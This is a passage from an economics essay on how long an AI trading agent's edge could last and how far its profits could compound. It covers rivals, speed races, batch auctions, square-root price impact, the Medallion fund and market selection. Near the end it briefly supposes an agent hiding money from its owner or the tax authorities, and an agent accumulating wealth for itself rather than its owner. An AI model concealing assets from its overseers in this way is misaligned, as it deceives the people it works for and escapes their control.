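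Nearly half the original return remained after publication, even though anyone could read these studies and the post-publication data cover 13 years for the average variable. With so many potential rivals, Kyle's model would predict almost none. Trading costs and risk explain at least some of the difference, because they deter traders who know about the return from competing for it. Returns stayed higher in portfolios of stocks that were expensive to trade or risky to hold. The figures also don't subtract trading costs, so part of the remaining 0.264% may be profit that nobody could collect.

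In a more recent case, Lopez-Lira and Tang (2023, last revised October 2025) asked GPT-4 whether news headlines were good or bad for the company's share price. *Can ChatGPT Forecast Stock Price Movements?* used about 159,000 headlines from October 2021 to May 2024, all later than the model's training data, so the model could not have already learned how prices moved. For overnight news, a simulated strategy of buying companies with good news and shorting those with bad news when the market opened earned an average of 34 basis points a day before costs. Since the strategy held both a bought and a shorted position, that is about 17 per dollar traded, close to the example agent's 20. However, much of the return came from small companies and from short selling, and Lopez-Lira and Tang think that only traders with very low costs, such as market makers, could exploit it.

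The strategy's Sharpe ratio fell from 6.54 in the last quarter of 2021 to 3.68 in 2022, 2.33 in 2023 and 1.22 in the first five months of 2024. A growing number of traders acting on the same reading of the news would produce this pattern, because their orders would move the price before the strategy could buy. Lopez-Lira and Tang call the evidence suggestive, but it may be weaker than that. OpenAI released ChatGPT at the end of November 2022 and GPT-4 the following March, so the largest drop came before traders could have used either. The first and last figures also cover very short periods, so their standard errors are large, about 2 and 1.5. The decline from 2023 to 2024 is well within that range.

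Comparing different kinds of news gives better evidence. Prices adjusted almost immediately after earnings reports and clinical trial results, which many investors follow closely, so GPT-4 had little to gain. After insiders' share dealings and presentations at specialist conferences, prices kept drifting in the direction GPT-4 had indicated. GPT-4 interpreted both kinds of news correctly, so the difference probably came from how many other traders had understood the news by the time the market opened.

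Rivals can now copy a simple idea much faster than they copied the academic ones. Paul Kedrosky, a venture capitalist and MIT research fellow, gave an example on the Atlanta Fed panel. Prediction markets take bets on whether an official will say particular words at a press conference, and people bet too much on words they have heard before. Anyone who always bet "no" made money until the *Wall Street Journal* described the strategy. By Kedrosky's account, the profit then lasted about two more hours, as traders rushed in with AI-written programs. He offered no data on the profits, and these are small markets where a little money moves prices a lot. The strategy also fits in one sentence and needs no research. Still, two hours is far shorter than the decade or more for the academic ideas, and cheap AI-written software probably accounts for some of the difference.

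In all three cases, the traders who removed the profit could read about the idea in a journal, a headline or a newspaper. An agent that found a pattern by itself would have no reason to publish it. Rivals would have to infer the pattern from prices or discover it independently, and until they did, the agent would be like the sole insider in Kyle's model.

### How many rivals an AI would have

If an agent's advantage comes from private data, N is the number of traders who have that data. If it comes from interpreting public information better than others, N depends on how many traders have an equally capable model.

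If a model is on public sale, thousands of rivals could have the same ability from the first day. Most leading models are available to paying customers, who connect their own software to them, even when the developers keep the internal parameters private. If the example agent's edge came only from such a model, any fund could rent the same ability, and the edge would last roughly until other funds noticed it.

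Rivals would have to wait if the developer kept the model to itself or restricted who could use it. One measure of that wait is the lag between the best closed models and open-weight models, whose parameters anyone can download. The research group Epoch AI reported in May 2026 that the lag had averaged four months since January on its index of general capability. That was longer than the three months it had found in October 2025, so the gap isn't steadily closing.

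The lag also varies by task. Epoch AI's *Open-weight models*, a running list of the group's findings, puts it at six to seven months in cybersecurity as of October 2026. A UK government institute had estimated four to seven months, according to Semafor's *Open-weight AI models are catching up to the frontier, analysis finds* (2026). Neither estimate covers trading, where the lag could be shorter or longer. If no rival matched the example agent's edge for four months, or 84 trading days, its capital could grow by about 18% before costs, or about 34% over seven months.

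These estimates measure the lag from when the public can test the closed model, but its developer has it earlier. Epoch AI's May data list Google DeepMind's AI Co-Mathematician as unreleased and give it no score. If a laboratory used a model internally for three months before releasing it, and an open-weight equivalent appeared four months after that, outsiders who relied on open weights would be seven months behind. Other laboratories might have equally good unreleased models, and no public index could count those rivals.

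The future number of laboratories is disputed. Vipra and Korinek (2024), in *Market concentration implications of foundation models*, expected the market for the most capable models to concentrate. Training such a model has a very large fixed cost, while each additional use costs little, so a firm's average cost falls as it gains customers. The same model can edit text, check code and give health advice, so one investment serves many industries. They expected intense competition among developers of less capable models. Foucault made a similar argument about firms that use AI to trade. Computing power and skilled analysts are large fixed costs, so the first firms to pay for them may gain an advantage that discourages others from entering.

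Goldstein and Salib (2026), in *AI Is not a Natural Monopoly*, argue that developing a leading AI model costs far more than catching up to it. OpenAI spent more than $100 million training GPT-4, the best model of 2023. In late 2024 the Chinese company DeepSeek trained a better one for just over $5 million. Critics object that DeepSeek's figure excludes research costs, but Goldstein and Salib answer that OpenAI's does too and that others can now reuse the research. They also cite an estimate that training costs halve every eight months, which would reduce the cost of a $100 million model to $12.5 million in two years. Because each further gain in performance takes far more computing power than the last, a model nearly as good as the best costs much less. Goldstein and Salib put the typical follower about six months behind and conclude that any period of monopoly profit will be short.

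The two sides agree that competition is strong behind the frontier, and falling training costs make a lasting monopoly over models look unlikely. But a six-month lead is very long for a trader, even though it is short for a company selling AI. The price movements that GPT-4 predicted were over in a day or two, so a trader with that lead could exploit more than sixty of them in succession before followers caught up. Falling training costs would eventually bring rivals, but the leader would keep what it had already earned.

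Other leading companies would be the stronger check during those months. Goldstein and Salib count three or four companies at the frontier, several of which have held the top position in recent years. In the earlier example, three equally informed traders who competed would earn $28,900 each, less than a third of what a single informed trader would earn. Together, though, they would still take 87% as much from the uninformed traders as the single informed trader would.

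## When the prize goes to the fastest: evidence from speed races

In Kyle's model, rivals with the same information reduce one another's profits because their orders all move the same price. Most exchanges instead process messages one at a time, so the first order to reach a mispriced offer takes it at the posted price. Traders who arrive later get nothing, however well they understood the news. Extra rivals therefore lower each trader's chance of being first without reducing the profit from being first.

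### A race for an out-of-date quote

High-frequency trading is automated trading in which being first by thousandths or millionths of a second decides the profit. Its most contested form is latency arbitrage, in which traders see a public price change in one place and race to trade against quotes elsewhere that don't yet reflect it. (Latency is the delay between a signal and the response to it.)

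Suppose a market maker in New Jersey offers 1,000 shares of a fund that tracks the S&P 500 index, at $500.01 each. In Chicago, the price of futures on the same index jumps, which implies that a share of the fund is now worth $500.10. The offer is now 9 cents too low, so the market maker sends a message to cancel it, while several high-frequency traders send orders to buy. The trader whose order arrives first makes $90 at the market maker's expense, unless the cancellation arrives before it.

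Everyone in this race saw the same price change and understood it. Budish, Cramton and Shim (2015), in *The High-Frequency Trading Arms Race*, showed that somebody would profit even if all the traders received the news at the same instant and had equally fast machines, because the exchange's computer handles messages one by one and one of them has to come first. If ten equally fast firms compete, and one has posted a quote that the other nine try to trade against, the firm that posted it cancels in time in only one race out of ten. It has to recover its losses from the other nine races by quoting a wider spread, which ordinary investors pay.

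Budish and colleagues also measured how the race to exploit price gaps between Chicago futures and the New York fund changed over time. The median opportunity lasted about 97 milliseconds in 2005 and about 7 milliseconds in 2011, but the typical profit per opportunity barely changed, and the number of opportunities depended mainly on market volatility. Six years of competition had made the race faster without shrinking the prize, which they put at roughly $75 million a year for this one pair of securities. By contrast, the stock-picking patterns that McLean and Pontiff studied lost more than half their return after publication.

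### What the London exchange's messages showed

Ordinary market data leave out the losers of these races, because an order that arrives too late changes nothing in the order book. Aquilina, Budish and O'Neill (2021), in *Quantifying the high-frequency trading "arms race"*, included the losers by using about 2.2 billion messages that the London Stock Exchange provided at the request of Britain's financial regulator. The messages covered the 350 largest listed companies over 43 trading days in 2015 and included the exchange's replies to traders whose orders or cancellations had failed. The researchers counted a race whenever at least two participants tried to act on the same quote at almost the same moment and at least one succeeded and one failed.

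The average share in the FTSE 100, the index of the largest companies, had 537 races a day, or about one a minute. The winner most often beat the next trader by 5 to 10 microseconds (millionths of a second). Light in a fibre-optic cable travels a kilometre or two in that time. In about 4% of races, the winning message reached the exchange slightly after a losing one but was processed first because of random delays in the exchange's computers. Races accounted for 22% of all FTSE 100 trading volume.

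An average race was worth only about £2, and in a fifth of races the winner's trade was at a loss one second later. But there were so many races that their profits came to 0.42 basis points of all trading, or 0.53 basis points of trading outside races. Aquilina and colleagues estimate the total at about £60 million a year in Britain and, by extrapolation, about $5 billion a year in stock markets worldwide. The worldwide figure ranges from $2.3 billion to $8.4 billion, depending on how close together two messages must be to count as a race. It assumes that London's pattern holds elsewhere and leaves out futures, bonds, currencies and options.

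Six firms won 82% of the races. They also made 87% of the losing attempts, so they were largely racing one another, and none of them could count on winning. Of the quotes taken in races, the six took about 80% but had posted only about 42%, so they were often taking quotes posted by somebody else.

The example agent trades once a day, so it would not take part in these races, but it would help pay for them through wider spreads. If the cost in the United States were the same as in London, the agent would pay about $530 a day to trade $10 million. That hardly matters to an agent that earns $20,000 a day, but it is more than a sixth of the profit for one with a more realistic edge of 3 basis points, which earns $3,000.

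### Being faster than the others

The London data cover only nine weeks, which is too short to show whether the same firms keep winning. *Risk and Return in High-Frequency Trading* (Baron, Brogaard and colleagues, 2017) followed 16 high-frequency firms in 25 large Swedish stocks from 2010 to 2014. It estimated each firm's fastest reaction time every month from how soon the firm sent its own order after another trader had traded against one of its quotes. The fastest firm's reaction time fell from about 62 microseconds to about 10 over the five years.

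A firm's speed rank explained its revenue much better than its speed in microseconds did. Firms outside the fastest five earned about 10,900 kronor a day on average, or roughly $1,400 at the exchange rate of late 2014. Being in the top five added about 15,500 kronor, and being the fastest added another 24,600, so the leader earned nearly five times as much as firms outside the top five. It reached more of the profitable trades first, but didn't make significantly more on each krona it traded.

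Fast firms might earn more because they are better managed, not because they are fast. To test this, Baron and colleagues studied what happened when the Stockholm exchange offered traders a faster connection in 2011 and again in 2012. Three firms moved up the speed ranking afterwards and four moved down, and revenues grew more at the firms that moved up. The researchers call this result suggestive, which seems right for a sample of seven firms.

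The leaders also tended to stay ahead. A firm whose revenue was above average in one month kept about 63% of that lead in the next. Total revenue across the industry didn't fall over the five years, and it stayed about as concentrated as if three equal firms had shared it. New firms entered, but they were typically slower, earned less and were more likely to leave. Profits didn't drift down as the industry matured, contrary to the ordinary economic account of competition.

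However, the cost to other traders was small. The 16 firms' combined revenue was between 0.11 and 0.43 basis points of what other traders bought and sold, with a slight upward trend. This is lower than the London figure, even though it covers all the firms' trading, not only races. One likely reason is that money the fast firms take from each other cancels out in their combined revenue.

### Who keeps the prize

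Suppose the races in some market are worth $10 million a year, and being fast enough to take part costs a firm $1 million a year, including an ordinary return on its capital. If N equally fast firms enter, each can expect

$10 million / N − $1 million

so entering pays until there are ten of them. The ten firms then spend $10 million a year on antennas, chips and engineers in order to divide $10 million. Competition has cut every firm's rent to zero, but the traders whose quotes they hit still lose $10 million a year.

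Suppose one agent is better than the rest and wins a fixed share of the races, while its rivals split the other wins equally. Each rival keeps competing only as long as its share of the prize covers its costs.

| Share of races the agent can win | Rivals that can afford to stay | Agent's yearly rent |
|---|---|---|
| 10% | 9 | $0 |
| 50% | 5 | $4 million |
| 80% | 2 | $7 million |
| More than 90% | 0 | $9 million |

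Above 90%, what remains of the prize won't support even one rival. The others leave, the agent wins every race, and it keeps $9 million a year. Slower traders still lose $10 million, as they did when there were ten racers, but the money that used to pay for nine rivals' equipment is now the agent's profit.

An AI with a lasting lead in speed would be in this position. The lead could be small, because only rank counts. A few dozen microseconds would probably be enough if the margin was well above the random delays inside the exchange. The lead's duration would matter far more than its size. If rivals caught up after four months, the recent lag for open-weight AI models, the AI would collect about $3 million after costs and then become one of ten racers.

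There is some reason to doubt that a very capable AI would have such a lead. A large language model takes a sizeable fraction of a second to answer a question, while simple programs, some built directly into chips, settle these races in microseconds. (A person takes about a quarter of a second to react, so no firm in these races can have a human approve each order.) The AI would have to contribute beforehand, by designing better chips, software and network routes. Rivals with good AI systems could do the same, and none of them can send a signal faster than light. But small differences in distance and equipment would remain, and in Sweden the fastest firm kept earning much more than the others even as the rest of the top five closed most of the gap in reaction time.

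Real trading firms keep more of their revenue than the ten equal firms in the example. Baron and colleagues collected the public filings of several high-frequency firms for 2009 to 2015 and found trading profits of 27% to 65% of trading revenue. Fixed costs, such as equipment, communications and technology, took 18% of trading revenue at Virtu in 2014, 23% at KCG and 27% at Flow Traders. Virtu told prospective investors that it had lost money on only one of 1,238 trading days. Most firms that publish accounts have succeeded, so these margins are a poor guide to what an average entrant could expect.

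The largest automated trading firms now earn far more than that. Jane Street had net trading revenue of about $20.5 billion in 2024, and Citadel Securities had about $9.7 billion. Their combined revenue is six times the estimated worldwide prize from races in shares, so most of it must come from other business, such as quoting prices for bonds, options and funds, or holding positions for longer. Speed helps with some of that business too. Still, an agent that won every stock market race in the world would earn about $5 billion a year, and couldn't raise that by investing more, because the prize depends on how many outdated quotes other traders leave in the market.

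### Selling the right to go first

Some cryptocurrency networks sell priority instead of leaving traders to race for it. Arbitrum, a network that processes transactions for the larger Ethereum network, started in April 2025 with an auction called Timeboost. Traders submit secret bids for an express lane that lasts one minute. The highest bidder wins it and pays the second-highest bid, while everyone else's transactions wait an extra 200 milliseconds.

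In principle, this turns money that traders would have spent on speed into income for the network. If two bidders each expect to make $30 from a minute in the express lane, both should bid about $30, and the winner will pay the network nearly all of its gain. With only one serious bidder, the price drops towards the minimum the network accepts.

Messias and Torres (2025), in *The Express Lane to Spam and Centralization*, examined 494,608 of these auctions, in data that now run to April 2026. Of the 32 bidders that won at least once, three won 99.74% of the auctions: the trading firms Selini Capital and Wintermute, and a reseller called Kairos. Half of the auctions drew at most two bids. Selini and Wintermute regularly bid against each other until February 2026, when Kairos began offering a service designed for their kind of trading and charging per transaction. Both firms started using it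 and bid less themselves. Kairos then won about 91% of auctions, and the average price fell to $5.65, from a range of $10 to $30.

The network collected about $7.1 million in a year. Messias and Torres estimate that arbitrage through the express lane earned more than twice what the winners paid for it, so the traders kept over half of the earnings even though the network auctioned the lane every minute. The auction didn't eliminate wasted effort either, since about 30% of the express-lane transactions failed.

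Concentration has also increased on Ethereum itself, where there is no such auction for a lane. Ethereum adds a block of transactions every 12 seconds, and companies called builders choose which transactions go into it and in what order. Traders who spot a gap between prices on Ethereum and prices on a central exchange such as Binance pay a builder to put their trade near the top. *Measuring CEX-DEX Extracted Value and Searcher Profitability* (Wu, Sui and colleagues, 2025) estimates that 19 firms made $233.8 million this way, before paying the builders, between August 2023 and March 2025. Three firms took about three-quarters of it. The number of significant competitors fell from 23 to 11, and by early 2025 the top three had 90% of the volume.

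One of the leaders had been a minor participant until about June 2024, so newcomers could still rise. But a good position increasingly depended on ties to a builder. Some traders worked with a single builder and gave it most of their gains, occasionally taking a net loss. Wu and colleagues think these arrangements probably strengthened both partners against their rivals. Two of the three dominant builders also ran their own trading operations. An AI with enough money might therefore not need to be the fastest if it could buy a builder, since builders decide whose trades go first.

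### Batch auctions and speed bumps

Budish and colleagues argue that speed races result from how exchanges process orders, and that exchanges could fix the problem with frequent batch auctions. An exchange would collect orders for, say, a tenth of a second and then match them all at a single price. A trader who is 5 microseconds faster than a rival would benefit from that lead only if news broke in a particular 5-microsecond window just before the batch closed, about once in 20,000 times.

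In the other 19,999 cases, the market maker has time to cancel the outdated offer. If the market maker doesn't, the traders who want the shares must outbid one another. In the earlier example, a trader bidding $500.05 for the fund would lose to one bidding $500.08, and the price would end up close to $500.10. The market maker would sell at about the right price, so traders would have almost no profit to race for.

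Aquilina and colleagues calculate that ending the races would cut the cost of trading by 17%, which is the 0.53 basis points divided by the average spread in their data, slightly more than 3 basis points. The calculation assumes that market makers would pass on all their savings. The London data support the idea that races cause market makers' losses. Market makers, including the fastest firms, lost money on quotes that others hit in races and made a modest profit on the rest. In a letter to the US futures regulator, Budish, Cramton and Shim predicted that batching would probably also make small flash crashes less likely, because market makers would offer more shares at each price. High-frequency traders' part in the large crash of May 2010 is a separate question.

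A less drastic change is a speed bump, which delays incoming orders by a fixed time. Delaying every message equally does little, because the messages still arrive in the same order, unless the exchange updates quotes during the delay. Some exchanges have therefore proposed delaying only orders that would trade against an existing quote. With a one-millisecond delay, a market maker who reacts 900 microseconds after a faster trader can still cancel a quote before that trader's order reaches it. But market makers can also use the delay to withdraw quotes when ordinary investors' orders are already on their way, so investors may get worse prices than those displayed. Exchanges in Chicago, New York and London proposed speed bumps between 2015 and 2019, but regulators reached no broad agreement about them.

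Exchanges have their own reason to preserve the speed race. In a talk presented in a16z crypto's *High-frequency trading and the design of financial markets*, Budish explains that they make their money mainly from selling data and fast connections, not from trading fees. An exchange that made speed worthless would give up one of its best products.

Defenders of fast trading reply that it has made trading cheaper for everyone. Trading costs did fall a great deal as computers replaced people on trading floors, but Aquilina and colleagues point out that most of the fall came between the mid-1990s and the mid-2000s, before firms were competing over microseconds. But newer evidence supports the defenders. Baron and colleagues estimate that high-frequency trading costs others less than a tenth of what it costs to cross the spread, and they cite research by Brogaard and Garriott finding that markets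 became more liquid as more high-frequency traders competed.

These findings are compatible. Automated market makers can quote cheaply because they need few staff and adjust their prices quickly, and they could still do so in a market that ran ten auctions a second. The benefit to investors is much less clear when a firm cuts its reaction time from 15 microseconds to 10. The case for batch auctions is therefore fairly strong in theory, though the 17% saving is still an estimate.

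Batch auctions would not restrain an agent whose advantage was better judgement, and might even help it. Five microseconds is enough time only for a very simple program, but in a tenth of a second an agent could run a much larger model on the news before bidding.

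## How far trading profits can compound

Traders who compete on speed are competing for a fixed amount of profit, but an agent with better judgement can earn more by investing more, until its own orders move prices enough to stop its growth. Researchers have measured this price impact for orders of different sizes, so we can estimate that limit.

### The square-root law

In Kyle's model, doubling an order doubles its price impact. In real markets, doubling a large order raises its impact by only about 41%, because impact grows with the square root of the order's size. If a stock's daily volatility is σ and traders exchange V dollars of it a day, an order for Q dollars moves the price by roughly

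Y × σ × √(Q / V)

where Y is a constant near 1. An order for 1% of the day's volume therefore moves the price by about a tenth of the daily volatility. Tóth, Lempérière and colleagues (2011), in *Anomalous price impact and the critical nature of liquidity in financial markets*, found this pattern in nearly 500,000 futures trades, with exponents of 0.5 to 0.6. (A square root is an exponent of 0.5.)

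The best evidence comes from Sato and Kanazawa's *Does the square-root price impact law belong to the strict universal scalings?* (2024), which used records of every trading account on the Tokyo Stock Exchange from 2012 to 2019. They treated a trader's consecutive purchases of a stock within a day as one large order, and did the same for sales. They then estimated the exponent separately for 2,299 sets of stock data. The estimates averaged 0.489 and varied only slightly more than they would by chance if the true exponent were exactly one half for every stock. Earlier studies, many based on a single firm's private records, found exponents between 0.4 and 0.7 in shares, futures, options and bitcoin.

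The example agent trades US stocks. In *Empirical Confirmation of the Square-Root Law of Market Impact*, Vasaikar (2026) tested the law on one such stock, Apple, over 178 trading days and found that a square root fitted the data better than a straight line or a logarithm. But the exchange's data are anonymous, so Vasaikar had to infer which trades belonged to the same order.

The reason the law holds is still unsettled. Tóth and colleagues suggest that few traders are willing to sell very close to the current price, and that the number added by each further small rise grows in proportion to how far the price has already risen. If so, moving the price twice as far takes four times as many shares. *Order Splitting and Liquidity Replenishment Are Jointly Necessary for the Square-Root Law* (2026) removed suspected causes from a market model one at a time. The law broke down only when large traders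 stopped splitting their orders or when new offers stopped replacing the ones those traders had used up.

An agent cannot easily avoid the cost of its price impact. *The "double" square-root law* (2025) reports that impact is roughly the same regardless of how many pieces a trader splits an order into or how long the trader takes to complete it. *The Subtle Interplay between Square-root Impact, Order Imbalance & Volatility* (2025) notes that impact fades on average once the order ends, so the agent also can't count on selling at the price its buying produced.

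### Where the example agent stops growing

In the example, daily volatility is 200 basis points and daily volume is $1 billion. With Y at 1, the agent's first $20,000 order in a stock has an impact of 200 × √(20,000 / 1,000,000,000), or about 0.9 basis points. Subtracting that once from the edge of 20 basis points, and ignoring all other costs, leaves 19.1 basis points. At that rate, the agent's capital would grow by about 62% in a year, compared with 65% without impact.

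As the agent grows, it pays more impact on every dollar it trades. If its edge is e, its daily profit in one stock is

Q × (e − σ√(Q / V))

Profit is largest when market impact equals two-thirds of the edge. For the example agent, that happens at about $4.4 million per stock, or 0.44% of daily volume. It then has $2.2 billion invested and earns 6.7 basis points a day after impact, or about $373 million a year. The agent would have to invest any further capital elsewhere, because adding it to the same trades would reduce profit, which would reach zero at $5 billion invested. At $10 billion, impact would be 28 basis points and the agent would lose about $8 million a day even though its forecasts were accurate.

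Reaching $2.2 billion from $10 million would take the agent about 15 years if it reinvested everything, compared with about 11 years if its trades didn't move prices. Borrowing would get it there sooner but wouldn't raise the limit. Once it had $2.2 billion, its profit would stay at $373 million a year, so its wealth would grow by a fixed amount each year rather than a fixed percentage.

The limit is much less certain than the shape of the law, because maximum profit is inversely proportional to the square of Y. Vasaikar estimates that Y is 0.69, or 0.34 after correcting for bias, and the lower figure would raise the limit to $3.2 billion a year. Sato and Kanazawa's average is 0.84, but they measured volatility as the gap between the day's highest and lowest prices. For a random walk, that gap averages about 1.6 standard deviations, so their figure corresponds to a Y of about 1.3 here, which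 would lower the limit to roughly $210 million a year.

Holding positions for longer would raise the agent's capacity. *Factor Models for Alpha Streams* (2014) shows that a strategy's capacity increases as its turnover falls. If the example agent could earn 20 basis points on each of two successive days from the same position, it would have 40 basis points to cover a single day's price impact. It could then hold four times as much and earn four times the maximum profit. A strategy can therefore use much more money if its information stays useful for longer.

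### Why a small edge earns so little

Putting the best position back into the profit formula gives the most the agent can earn in one stock each day:

(4/27) × V × e³ / σ²

Maximum profit thus rises with the cube of the edge. Doubling the edge lets the agent invest four times as much and keep twice as much profit per dollar, so it earns eight times as much.

| Edge per day | Best position per stock | Total invested | Maximum profit per year |
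|---|---|---|---|
| 3 basis points | $100,000 | $50 million | $1.3 million |
| 10 basis points | $1.1 million | $556 million | $47 million |
| 20 basis points | $4.4 million | $2.2 billion | $373 million |
| 40 basis points | $17.8 million | $8.9 billion | $3.0 billion |

An AI agent with an edge of 3 basis points, near the top of the realistic range today, would earn at most $1.3 million a year from these 500 large stocks. After market impact, it would keep only 1 basis point on each dollar, which the bid-ask spread would probably wipe out. Capacity is therefore a very strong check on an agent slightly better than the market, but a much weaker one if the agent is far better.

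Maximum profit scales with the cube of the agent's edge, so rivals reduce profit proportionally more than they reduce the edge. One large rival with the same information would halve the example agent's edge, which would cut its maximum profit from $373 million to $47 million. Ten such rivals would cut it to about $280,000.

How fast profit rises with the edge depends on the exponent in the impact law. With an exponent of 0.6, profit would rise with the edge to the power 2.7, and with the linear impact of Kyle's model it would rise with the square. *The Cost of Misspecifying Price Impact* (Hey, Bouchaud and colleagues, 2023) derives the two-thirds rule for forecasts that stay valid for a long time, and estimates an exponent of 0.48 from about 190,000 futures orders. It also finds that a trader who overestimates the cost of large orders trades too little and misses some profit, while one who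 underestimates it can lose money even with accurate forecasts.

### A fund that stopped growing

The closest real equivalent to the example agent is the Medallion fund of Renaissance Technologies, a firm founded by the mathematician Jim Simons, where scientists use computers to find patterns in prices. Medallion returned an average of 66% a year before fees from 1988 to 2018 and never had a losing year. In a 2020 paper, the finance professor Bradford Cornell asked whether the fund was the ultimate counterexample to efficient markets. He had never seen anything like it in thousands of papers on investment performance, according to Institutional Investor's *Famed Medallion Fund Stretches Explanation to the Limit Professor Claims*.

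Competitors tried for decades to copy Renaissance's Medallion fund and failed, which is strong evidence that rivals don't always remove an advantage. But the fund didn't compound in the way its returns suggest. Oster and Burton (2024) report in *The 'Quant King' who shook the world of hedge funds* that Simons believed its programs would stop working if the fund grew too large. Renaissance stopped accepting new money from clients in 1993 and removed outside investors in 2005. It paid out profits every year, which kept the fund at around $10 billion.

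Guo and Liu (2024), in *Is the annualized compounded return of Medallion over 35%?*, calculated that if Medallion had started with $20 million and reinvested everything at its actual yearly returns, it would have had $78 trillion by the end of 2018, more than the value of the entire US stock market. It actually made a little over $100 billion in total. If investors had kept their payouts as cash, their money would have grown by 31.8% a year over the 31 years. By that measure, growth had slowed greatly by 2018, when Medallion earned 76% on the capital in the fund but added only 8% to everything it had made so far. Guo and Liu also estimate that Simons's own wealth grew by about 26% a year, although they had to guess how much he had at the start.

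Medallion's average return was higher at $10 billion than when the fund was small, so its record can't be used to estimate how quickly returns would have fallen if it had kept growing. Renaissance chose the cap on the fund's size, and nobody outside the firm knows whether it was exactly right. But the owners, who had their own money in the fund, withdrew several billion dollars a year rather than reinvest it at an apparent return of 70%. They evidently expected to earn far less on the additional money.

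At that size Medallion made about $7 billion a year, 19 times the example agent's maximum. The agent would need an edge of about 53 basis points a day in its 500 stocks to match that. Medallion also trades bonds and commodities, so its edge per dollar may be smaller.

### When outsiders supply the money

Most successful funds accept outside money. Berk and Green (2004) modelled what happens when they do in *Mutual Fund Flows and Performance in Rational Markets*. In their model, managers differ in skill, but every fund's costs rise faster than its size. Investors judge skill from past returns and move money into any fund they expect to beat an index fund of equal risk. The inflow raises the fund's costs and lowers its return until investors expect to do no better than in the index fund, and the manager keeps the entire value of the skill as fees.

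Suppose the example agent's owner opened it to investors and charged 1% a year. Investors would add money until the fund reached $37.3 billion, where the fees would equal the agent's maximum profit of $373 million. The agent would trade $2.2 billion of that and put the rest in the index. After fees, investors would earn no more than the index. Someone who looked only at their returns would conclude that the agent had no skill, even though its owner was earning $373 million a year from it. Unremarkable returns to investors in a large AI-run fund would therefore be weak evidence that the AI had no edge.

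Farnsworth (2025), in *Mutual Fund Flows and Performance in Rational Markets (Revisited)*, argues that the model treats departures from the best fund size incorrectly, and proposes an alternative. An early version of *How Much Does Size Erode Mutual Fund Performance?*, which Reuter and Zitzewitz (2021) later published, also found little evidence for the model's central assumption that size reduces returns. It used the fact that Morningstar rates funds in discrete steps, so two funds with almost identical returns can get different ratings, and the one with the better rating then attracts more money. This result probably doesn't carry over to an agent like the example, which replaces its whole portfolio every day. A typical mutual fund holds shares for months, so it can grow much larger before price impact matters.

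### Who ends up with the wealth

In the very long run, competition could amplify an agent by moving wealth to it from investors who forecast worse or spend more. Economists call this market selection and usually study it in complete markets, where for every possible future circumstance people can buy a contract that pays out if it occurs.

Suppose Ann and Bob have $100 each and bet every year on an event whose true probability is 50%. Ann knows this, but Bob thinks it is 60%. Each splits their money between two contracts in proportion to their beliefs, so a contract that pays $1 if the event happens costs 55 cents and the opposite contract costs 45 cents. If the event happens, Ann has $90.91 and Bob has $109.09. If it doesn't, Ann has $111.11 and Bob has $88.89. After one year of each kind, Ann is about 4% richer than Bob. Over many years, good and bad luck cancel out and this small gain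 compounds.

Sandroni (2000), in *Do Markets Favor Agents able to Make Accurate Predictions?*, proved that when investors are equally patient and some of them have correct beliefs, everyone with persistently wrong beliefs eventually loses nearly everything. Blume and Easley (2006), in *If You're so Smart, why Aren't You Rich?*, extended the result to a broad class of complete markets and showed that only patience and beliefs determine who survives. Blume and Easley (2008), in *Market Selection and Asset Pricing*, combine the two in a survival index:

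log β − D

β is the investor's discount factor, the weight given to next year's consumption compared with this year's. In their simplest example, an investor with a discount factor of 0.98 saves 98% of wealth each year and spends 2%. D measures how wrong the investor's beliefs are. It is the sum, over all possible outcomes, of p × log(p/q), where p is the true probability of an outcome and q is the probability the investor gives it. D is zero if the beliefs are exactly right. In that example, the logarithm of one investor's wealth relative to another's grows on average by the difference between their indices.

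If two investors both have correct beliefs and their discount factors are 0.98 and 0.96, the logs of those factors differ by log(0.98/0.96), or about 0.0206 a year, so the first investor's relative wealth doubles in about 34 years. Bob's error gives a D of 0.0204, so Ann's relative wealth also doubles in about 34 years if they are equally patient. But Ann could use her better forecasts more often, and if they made such a bet every trading day, her relative wealth would double in about 34 trading days.

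Market selection favours an agent that accumulates for itself over one that works for an owner, even though both face the same prices. An agent that never spends anything has a discount factor close to 1. It would gain on everyone else by saving alone, even if its forecasts were no better than theirs, but extremely slowly. US shares were worth about $51 trillion at the end of 2020. If their owners spent 4% of their wealth a year and the agent started with $10 million, it would take about 380 years to become as rich as all of them together. It could do so within a human lifetime only if its forecasts were better than theirs.

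Better forecasts also become less profitable as their holder grows richer. In the example, the price of each contract is the average of Ann's and Bob's beliefs, weighted by their wealth. As Ann's share grows, the price approaches her own estimate of 50 cents and she gains less from each bet, though Bob keeps falling further behind. An agent's share of total wealth could therefore gradually increase even though its returns are limited.

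Real markets differ from the theory in ways that mostly weaken selection. They are incomplete. For example, nobody can buy a contract on what their own job will pay in 20 years. *Market Competition and Selection* (Blume and Easley, 2007) explains that investors with correct beliefs can lose out in such markets. If optimists bid up the price of an asset, well-informed investors may reasonably spend more now and save less. The optimists save more and end up with the wealth. Attitudes to risk, which don't affect survival in complete markets, can also matter in incomplete ones.

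Even the complete-markets result assumes investors who would never risk losing everything. An agent designed to maximise its average wealth might take that risk. If each bet has a 54% chance of doubling the stake and a 46% chance of losing it, betting everything each time gives the highest average wealth, but the agent would survive ten bets only about 0.2% of the time. An agent following the Kelly rule, which maximises long-run growth, would bet 8% of its wealth each time.

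Taxes and owners' withdrawals also slow growth. A 30% tax on profits would reduce the example agent's initial growth from 62% to about 43% a year, and if its owner withdrew half of the remaining profit, growth would fall to about 22%. In the long-run theory, withdrawing 2% of an agent's capital every year has about the same effect as lowering its discount factor from 0.98 to 0.96. An agent that could hide money from its owner or the tax authorities would avoid these losses, and a more profitable agent would have more money to hide.

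### Spreading into other markets

An agent at its limit could trade in other markets, but the square-root law seems to apply in most markets where researchers have tested it. Each new market has its own capacity, so maximum profit rises in proportion to the number of similar markets. Adding markets is far less powerful than improving the agent's edge. With an edge of 3 basis points, an agent would need 148,000 stocks like those in the example to earn $373 million a year, far more than exist.

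A single market can be small for a large fund. *Forecast-to-Fill* (2025) simulated a strategy for trading gold futures and found that growth rose with the amount invested up to a point, then fell. Its stress tests suggest that the strategy could grow only to less than $1 billion, even though gold is one of the most heavily traded commodities.

Hedge funds get around this by combining many strategies. Millennium has about 330 investment teams managing more than $86.3 billion, an average of about $260 million each, Institutional Investor reports. It earned 10.5% in 2025 and has averaged 14% a year since 1989, good returns but far below Medallion's. Fortune (2026) reported that a Bridgewater fund relying mainly on machine learning had raised more than $5 billion and gained 11% in 2025. So software can already manage that much money profitably, although we can't tell from the 11% gain how much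 came from skill.

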